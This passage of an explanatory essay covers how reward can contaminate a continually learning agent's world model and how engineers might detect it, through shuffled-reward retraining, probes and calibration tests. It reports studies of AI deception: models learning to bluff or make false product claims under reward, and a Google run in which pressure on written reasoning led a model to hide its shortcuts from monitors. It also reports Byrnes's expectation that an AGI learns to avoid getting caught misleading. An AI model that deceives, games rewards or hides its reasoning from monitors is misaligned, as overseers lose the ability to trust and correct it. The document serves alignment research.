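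Byrnes describes this as building an AGI's motivation on "a foundation of shifting sand". If a case fits some meanings of "human flourishing" but not others, the AGI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value, and become indifferent to people. This problem would remain even if the network's code never drifted, because it comes from changes in the AGI's understanding.

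Byrnes thinks people underestimate the danger because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". They judge unfamiliar cases by their own feelings, so the concept seems easy to extend. The AGI would have no such feelings. One commenter was unconvinced, pointing out that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes had addressed a similar objection in the essay, arguing that the internet contains so much science fiction that strange-sounding cases may not be new to a language model. The commenter's argument is more persuasive for a world model trained on human writing than for one trained mostly on video of kitchens.

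Letting reward shape an agent's desires for a while and then stopping wouldn't reliably help. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, so stopping early would leave an AGI that still misleads people but avoids getting caught. This is why he prefers to block particular updates to desires instead of stopping them all at a set time.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he presents the choice as a dilemma. If reward keeps updating the AGI's desires, what earns reward will eventually differ from what the designers intended as new situations arise. If the updates stop, the AGI's growing understanding will change what the earlier updates meant. Even keeping new technology out of the world wouldn't prevent this, since the AGI could change its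 concepts just by thinking about philosophy. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but now leans towards continuing the updates, as happens in people throughout their lives. Designers who agree with him will still need some way to keep that reward from influencing the world model.

### A controller that decides when to learn

In the monthly cycle, engineers decide when each kind of learning happens. Dupoux and colleagues propose giving this job to a controller inside the agent, called System M. It switches between System A, which learns by observation, and System B, which learns by acting towards a goal. System M receives a few summary signals, including prediction error, uncertainty and bodily signals such as energy levels or pain. In response, it opens or closes the connections between the other systems, the senses and a memory of past events.

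In a new home, for example, the controller might respond to high prediction error by letting System A learn while the robot looks around. Once the error fell, it could let System B start on the dishes. The controller could also disconnect the motors while the robot charged and train both systems from memory. The proposal is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues expect fully autonomous learning systems to be decades away.

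The controller's rules stay fixed for the agent's whole life, so a reward for clean glasses can't retrain them. But something has to produce those rules in the first place. Dupoux and colleagues propose a process modelled on evolution:

1. A set of parameters φ, comparable to a genome, specifies the controller M and the initial states of the other two systems, A₀ and B₀.
2. The agent lives a whole simulated life, during which A and B learn under M's control.
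3. A fitness function, which people write by hand, scores that life.
4. An optimiser adjusts φ to improve the score, over what might be millions of lives.

If the fitness function measures success at a task, it acts as a reward over generations. One controller might make the robot investigate every large prediction error, while another ignores errors in rooms without glasses. Over a simulated life, the first robot might shelve 90,000 glasses, and the second 100,000 because it spends no time studying bedrooms. An optimiser that counts glasses will keep the second controller. The robot's world model will then learn little about bedrooms, even though its controller responds only to prediction errors and never receives a reward.

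This process could also affect the world model directly, because φ sets the world model's initial state as well as the controller's rules. An optimiser could select initial weights that already represent glassware in fine detail. This can happen without a reward gradient passing through the world model, as it can when developers choose among trained versions by how much reward they earn.

Reward can also influence the data within a single life. Dupoux and colleagues describe an arrangement in which System B pursues its own reward and System A learns from the resulting experience. They consider this an advantage because it helps System A represent what matters for the task. In their alternative, System B looks for whatever System A is uncertain about, which is closer to Plan2Explore's curiosity. A controller meant to keep the world model reward-agnostic would have to favour this alternative,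 and it shouldn't receive signals that stand in for task reward.

Its designers would also need a different fitness function. Dupoux and colleagues recommend testing each system separately as well as the whole agent, and suggest judging System A by how well its perception generalises from few examples. A fitness function based on that test would favour controllers that gave the world model broad experience, provided the simulated homes had bedrooms and stairs as well as kitchens, and the test covered all of them.

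## Detecting reward contamination

A stop-gradient, a frozen encoder or a monthly schedule protects a world model from reward only if the engineers have implemented it correctly and haven't overlooked another way for reward to influence the model. For example, a replay rule that favours rewarded episodes can do this without causing any visible fault. The engineers therefore need to test for reward contamination, which is allocation or distortion that reward has caused in a world model meant to be reward-agnostic. Most of these tests require records that the engineers must start keeping before they deploy the robot.

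### Why a readable reward proves little

Even if a probe can predict reward from the latent state, reward may not have influenced the model, because an accurate model may need to represent reward as a fact about the world. For example, a dishwashing robot that has never earned a point still has reason to represent grease, which changes how a glass reflects light and how cloudy the dishwater becomes. Once the robot earns points for clean glasses, a probe can predict those points from what the model already represents about grease. Vakalis's models encoded the numbers that mattered for reward with or without a reward signal when every image showed those numbers.

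Even if a probe of the current latent state finds no trace of reward, the world model may still be contaminated, because the distortion can be in the dynamics model, where the probe can't detect it.

To learn what reward has changed, engineers have to compare the model with something else, such as a model trained without the real rewards, an earlier copy of the same model, or a record of what actually happened.

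### Retraining with shuffled rewards

Suppose the engineers have kept the robot's original world model and a log of everything it observed, did and earned in its first year. They can then run this test:

1. Train copy A from the original weights on the log, using the robot's own update rules.
2. Shuffle the rewards among the logged steps, so that the point for a clean glass might land on a step when the robot was charging.
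3. Train copy B from the same original weights on the shuffled log, with the same random seed and the same batches in the same order.
4. Compare the weights of the two encoders and the two dynamics models.

The reward heads, critics and actors will differ, because they have learned from different rewards. But if the engineers have blocked every reward gradient, each update to the world model has the form

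θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

where θ is the world model's weights, m is the optimiser's memory of earlier updates, and o and a are the observations and actions in the batch. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. Two copies that start out identical will therefore remain identical after every step, down to the last digit. If they don't, something that depends on reward has affected the update. It could be an unblocked gradient, a limit on gradient size that the world model shares with the reward head, or a rule that replaces little-used units and counts the reward head's use of them.

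Fixing the batches isolates these effects but hides any influence reward has on replay, so the engineers should repeat the test using the robot's own replay rule to choose the batches. If that rule ignores reward, the same seed will produce the same batches and the world models will still match.

Shuffling the rewards keeps their number and size but breaks their connection to events. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a similar control for language models. They rewarded some models for an answer only when a checker accepted the supporting evidence, and rewarded others at random, with the same average reward at the start of training. When the reward was slightly too low to favour honest answers, some models under the checker recovered from an early decline in honesty, while every model with random rewards ended up bluffing. The difference therefore came from what the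 rewards depended on. Reward also affected these models' data, because they generated new answers as they trained, but replaying a fixed log avoids this problem.

An exact comparison works only if repeating a training run gives the same result. Computers round each sum, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digit, and that difference can grow large over long training. Nijjer found that runs with the same seed could develop in qualitatively different ways. The engineers should therefore train copy A twice before training copy B. If the two versions of A differ, a mismatch between A and B does not prove contamination. They should also shuffle the rewards with a separate random-number generator, because drawing extra numbers from the main generator would change the later batches.

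Engineers can compare millions of weights quickly with a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does. Nijjer used checksums to confirm that a world model had stayed frozen while its actor retrained.

If the engineers can't repeat a run exactly, they need many copies of each kind. In the experiment where 9 of Vakalis's 20 runs crossed the probe's threshold, none had crossed it a quarter of the way through training. So a single pair of runs, or a comparison at one moment, could be misleading. Even if 9 of 10 copies with real rewards crossed such a threshold and only 4 of 10 with shuffled rewards did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

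The engineers can test for gradient leaks without a year of retraining. They can save the complete state of the training program, apply one update from it with the real rewards and another with shuffled rewards, and compare the results. Repeating this at random points in training would catch most coding errors, but it could miss a rare leak, such as one that starts when an unusually large reward triggers the limit on gradient size.

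Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the deployed model is free of reward's influence. If reward had already influenced the original weights, both copies would inherit that influence. Copy A must also match the model in the robot, or the engineers will have tested a different model from the one they deployed. And because both copies train on what the robot recorded while pursuing reward, the test can't detect any influence reward had through that data.

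### Comparing with neutral experience

To measure the data route, the engineers need a second log from a robot that didn't choose its actions to earn reward. This robot might follow a random timetable that sends it to every room equally often. The engineers train one world model on each log, blocking reward gradients in both, and compare the models' predictions on separate test scenes.

The sticky drawers show what this comparison could find. The reward-seeking robot pulled the kitchen drawer 990 times and the bedroom drawer 10 times, while a neutral robot might pull each 500 times. If both drawers open half the time, the standard errors of the estimates are as follows:

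| Log | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking robot | 0.016 | 0.158 |
| Neutral robot | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The reward-seeking robot's estimate is about seven times less precise than the neutral one in the bedroom but somewhat more precise in the kitchen. A test set drawn mostly from kitchen scenes would make the reward-seeking robot's model look better. The engineers have to decide in advance which situations matter and include enough of each.

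A robot cannot repeat the same year, so the two logs will differ in other ways. For example, a neutral robot would leave more glasses dirty, which might change how the family behaves. Engineers can control such differences better in a simulator, where they can start both robots in the same home and repeat the comparison many times.

If reward gradients do reach the world model, the engineers can train four copies of it to separate the effect of the rewards during training from the effect of the data. They train two copies on each of the two logs, one with the real rewards and one with shuffled rewards. Comparing copies that share a log measures the effect of the real rewards during training, and comparing the two shuffled-reward copies measures the effect of the data. Plan2Explore's comparison with an ordinary Dreamer agent couldn't separate these effects.

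### Probes with controls

Retraining takes time, so engineers may also want to inspect the running model. They need a saved reward-free copy of the model and a fixed set of test images from every room. Each month they can run the images through both models and use probes to see which information has become easier or harder to recover.

Probes need controls. A probe trained on shuffled labels should fail; if it succeeds, it may be memorising its examples. Another probe should recover something the model is known to represent, to confirm that the method works. When shuffled targets stopped Vakalis's model from learning the hidden numbers, a probe could still recover the distractor with an R² of 0.395. This showed that the encoder and the probe still worked, and that the hidden numbers were harder to recover.

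Even with these controls, a probe can miss useful information. In another of Vakalis's models, a linear probe recovered nothing from the route that used responses over time (R² of about −0.03), yet that route improved the model's predictions by about 0.015 nats per token. A probe result near zero therefore sets only a rough limit on how much information the model contains.

A probe used for months may also become inaccurate, because the encoder may move information within the latent state without losing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, encountered this problem when they trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in language models before and after fine-tuning. In one case, the two probes' directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.58). They therefore refitted the probe to each fine-tuned model and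 also checked the results with the original probe.

Using both kinds of probe gives the engineers more information than using either alone:

| Original probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still there in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | The encoder has moved or rescaled the information |
| Fails | Fails | The information has gone, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
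| Works | Fails | The refitting has gone wrong, perhaps because it used too few examples |

Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. An engineer who relied only on the original probe might have concluded that the model had lost the information.

### Why drift needs a comparison

A simple similarity score can be misleading too. One common score, linear centred kernel alignment, compares two models' codes for the same images. Each row of X holds one model's code for an image, and each row of Y holds the other's, after subtracting the average code from each:

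similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of codes is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other, so some harmless kinds of drift don't lower it.

But the features that vary most dominate the score. Suppose the reward-free copy records brightness, with variance 9, and grease, with variance 1, and the two are independent. If the new model keeps brightness unchanged but loses grease completely, the similarity is 81 / (√82 × 9), or about 0.994, even though the new model no longer distinguishes a clean glass from a greasy one. If it loses brightness and keeps grease, the similarity is only about 0.11. We can therefore learn little from a single score about whether the changes are related to reward.

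A world model can change a lot without being contaminated by reward. It has to change when the robot moves to a new home, and Nijjer's agent retained what it had learned about reward even as its latent state drifted. The engineers therefore need to know how much the model would have changed without the real rewards. The shuffled-reward copy provides this baseline because it has learned from the same images for the same length of time.

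Suppose reward gradients do reach the encoder, and the engineers compare how well probes recover two facts that were equally easy to read at the start. The numbers are R²:

| Fact | Original copy | After a year with shuffled rewards | After a year with real rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grease on glasses | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Position of houseplants | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With shuffled rewards, the gap between the two facts grows from 0 to 0.15 because of the year's data and ordinary learning. With real rewards it grows to 0.26, so the real rewards account for the other 0.11 if repeated runs give similar results. An engineer who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the whole gap to the gradients.

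Probes can find only what the engineers think to look for. To search more widely, the engineers can train a simple network to translate the new model's codes into the old model's. Where the translation fails, the new model may have lost information. Failures in the other direction show what it may have gained. In a more elaborate method, the engineers learn a single set of features from both models and look for features that only one model uses. They still have to work out what each feature represents and check whether it matters for reward. A new feature for cracked glass might be contamination, or it might have appeared because the robot saw cracked glass for the first time.

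### Whether forecasts favour what pays

Comparing latent states can reveal allocation, but distortion appears in predictions. Engineers can look for distortion by checking the model's calibration separately for favourable and unfavourable events. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match the frequency of events. A favourable event, such as a glass surviving the trip to the shelf, earns the robot reward, and an unfavourable one reduces its reward.

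Suppose the robot's world model forecasts 1,000 events at 70%:

| Events | Number | Share that occurred | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 500 | 60% | 10 percentage points |
| Unfavourable | 500 | 70% | 0 percentage points |

The model overestimates favourable events by 10 points and is accurate about unfavourable ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.03

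The gap is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. If the unfavourable events had also occurred only 60% of the time, the model would have been equally overconfident about both kinds of event, with no sign of a bias toward rewarded outcomes.

This calculation treats the events as independent. If a damp shelf makes ten glasses slip on the same evening, the engineers learn little more from those ten events than from one. In the extreme case, where events come in groups of ten with identical outcomes within each group, the standard error rises to about 0.095 and the gap is barely one standard error. Detecting a gap of only 2 points with the same confidence would take about 12,500 independent events of each kind.

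Even a reliable gap may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the favourable events in the sample happen 40% of the time on average and the unfavourable ones 70%, and a third of the variation in the model's forecasts is random error. When the model forecasts a favourable event at 70%, it will often have overestimated the probability by chance. The event's expected frequency is roughly 40% plus two-thirds of the 30-point difference between the forecast and the average, or 60%. For unfavourable events, a 70% forecast equals the average, so the expected frequency stays at 70%. This produces the pattern in the table without any influence from reward.

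The engineers can avoid this problem by comparing the average forecast with the average outcome over each whole group, instead of selecting events forecast at 70%, so that random errors cancel out. They can also test the reward-free copy on the same events, although it may be less accurate simply because it has never seen the home. A stronger test would train two models on the same log, one with the real rewards and one with every reward's sign reversed. If reward is distorting their forecasts, each model should overestimate the outcomes that its own rewards favour.

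### Why the robot's own plans are poor test cases

Forecasts are easiest to collect for the plans that the robot carries out, but choosing the plan with the highest forecast itself biases these forecasts upward. For example, the robot might consider ten ways to carry a tray, each with a true success rate of 50%. Its model estimates each rate with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen plan looks about 65% likely to succeed but actually succeeds half the time.

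Each estimate was unbiased before the robot made its choice, but by choosing the highest, it favoured a plan whose chance of success was overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. With 100 equally good plans, the chosen one would appear about 75% likely to succeed. The model would therefore appear to underestimate the chance of failure, and the same kind of gap that distortion causes would show up in the calibration test. A planner that compared more plans would make the apparent distortion worse, even though the world model hadn't changed.

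Engineers therefore have to choose test cases independently of the plan. They could pick a random action from a list of safe ones, record the model's forecast, and have the robot carry out the action regardless of the forecast. Or they could test forecasts of events that the robot doesn't influence, such as whether a toddler's tower of blocks will fall. But a list of safe actions leaves out the dangerous situations where distortion would matter most, and a model might be accurate about toy blocks but too optimistic about glasses.

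Another option is to have one world model choose the plan and a second one forecast its result. If the second model's random errors are independent of the first's, they didn't influence the choice, so they should still average zero. Any remaining optimism is more likely to come from training. But two models trained on the same recordings will share many errors, which brings back some of the selection bias.

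Calibration also can't show how reward influenced the model. A robot that always grips glasses firmly might overestimate the chance that a loosely held glass survives, even if no reward gradient has reached its model. The engineers would need the shuffled-reward test to find out whether gradients had contributed.

### A test that doesn't need outcomes

Waiting for thousands of outcomes is slow, so it would help to find bias in the forecasts themselves. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, attempted this with language models. They asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The scenarios covered subjects such as exams, business and health. The score for each pair was

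skew = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

A consistent model scores zero. Fourteen models had positive average scores, between 4.2 and 16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Two of Anthropic's models scored −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

The score is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems. It is the sum of the two estimates minus 100, so swapping them doesn't change it. A model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure scores +20, even though it rates the two as equally likely. A positive score might come from a tendency to give a high number to whatever the question mentions. A model that always gives 90% to success and 10% to failure scores zero, no matter how often the projects fail.

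For the same reason, this test wouldn't suit the household robot. Its dynamics model produces a single set of probabilities that add up to 1. A distorted model that gives a stack a 75% chance of standing also gives it a 25% chance of falling, so it would pass.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model into an assistant. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs, so post-training does affect models' stated probabilities. But it can include many kinds of training that don't use reward, and a stated probability may not reflect what the model internally represents.

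### Changed beliefs or changed statements

Language models make it possible to study this difference, because researchers can compare what a model asserts with other signs of what it has represented as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did this for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The models helped shoppers choose products. The researchers controlled whether each model's information showed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. For one model, Llama-3-8b, they measured how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

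| What the model's information showed | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's internal belief, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's explicit claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs (or consistently contradict them), and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. Reward training raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

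The claims changed so much that this conclusion is plausible, but the index can't rule out a change in beliefs. If training raised every internal probability by 10 points, the correlation with the claims would stay the same. The multiple-choice answer is also an output of the trained model, so reward might have affected it too. Because the prompt included the product information, the study mainly tested whether the model would report a fact it had just been given. It didn't test whether months of reward had changed what the model had learned about the world.

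Bottman and Oblomkov provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model a set of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. They rewarded the model for answering yes even without a valid proof, but for answering no only if it also correctly listed everything that could be derived. On the easier version of the task, the model could produce such a list about 77% of the time. If the two rewards were equal, falsely answering yes would therefore earn more reward on average than trying to justify a no.

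When the reward favoured bluffing strongly enough, the model ended up answering that almost every conclusion followed. Yet a linear probe that the researchers had fitted before the reward training could still read the correct answer from the model's internal state. The probe couldn't have adapted to the new behaviour, so reward had changed the model's answers while leaving at least some of its knowledge readable in the same form as before. The task was synthetic, and the researchers read the model's state at only one position in the text.

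Sturgeon and colleagues found that other kinds of training can change more than what a model says. They used historical figures to test whether models come to represent outdated ideas as true, such as that an invisible ether carries light. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers with a deeper form of character training. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

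For each method they measured three things. A truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, showed how far false statements had moved towards the true end. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth and asked whether it was sure, and tested whether it relied on the claim when answering a related question. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

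| Training | Shift on the truth probe | Defended the claim | Relied on it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model was tested on different statements from the others, so only large differences between the rows are informative. None of these methods rewarded the model for outcomes, so the results don't show how reward affects beliefs. They show that training can change a model's internal representation of truth, and that the measures can disagree. Character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the truth probe less than half as much.

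The same distinction between a changed statement and a changed belief applies to the household robot. If it overestimates the points it will earn from a tall stack, the fault may lie only in the reward head, which would be closer to a changed statement. The engineers can test this by checking related predictions. A distorted dynamics model would also predict no broken glass on the floor and no sound of a crash. If the dynamics model still predicts the crash while the reward head expects a point, only the reward head is wrong.

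### What researchers have run so far

Most of this evidence comes from language models trained for a fixed period. For world models that keep learning, several of the most informative tests appear to have been proposed but not run.

| Test | Closest experiment | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with shuffled rewards | Vakalis shuffled prediction targets in a DreamerV3-style model | Shuffle logged rewards and compare whole world models after continued learning |
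| Comparison with neutral data | Sekar and colleagues compared an exploring agent with a task-trained one | Block reward gradients in both and let learning continue |
| Probes of successive versions | Nijjer probed agents as they learned a series of puzzles | Add a shuffled-reward copy and facts that don't affect reward |
| Calibration by desirability | Cho and Koshiyama asked language models paired questions | Score a world model's forecasts against outcomes that it didn't help to select |

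Nijjer's study comes closest to testing optimism in a continually learning agent. After the actor had lost the skill, the reward head still predicted no reward in episodes where the agent had failed. That is encouraging, but the reward head was evaluating scenes the agent had already encoded from real images. To test for distortion, Nijjer would have had to use the dynamics model to predict success or failure before it happened.

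### When a detector becomes a training target

Adding a contamination test's result to the training loss can teach a network to pass the test without removing the contamination. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, the first encoding grease and the second encoding nothing, and a probe reads only the first. Penalising whatever the probe finds could move the information about grease into the second number, where the probe would miss it but the reward head could still use it.

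Google described a comparable failure in a language model in October 2026. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut to a high score. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on this written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

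Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving while its behaviour got worse. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change.

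The danger may depend on how training uses the detector. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Fel and colleagues in which a probe stayed largely reliable even when its score influenced training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. The gradient would have specified how to change the network's internal state to alter the score. Without it, the network had to find such a change by trial and error. Google's case shows that trial and error can sometimes succeed, at least when the detector reads text that the network writes.

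Choosing between finished models can cause a milder version of the same problem. If twenty versions all have a true contamination score of 0.5 and the test has a random error of 0.1, the lowest measured score will average about 0.31. Developers who release that version will think they have reduced contamination when they have only picked a lucky score. They should retest it on new cases and keep at least one detector out of both training and selection.

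The shuffled-reward test is harder to defeat in this way because it directly compares the weights of the two copies of the network. A network might learn to encode information in a form a probe can't detect, but if changing the rewards changes its weights, the copies won't match.
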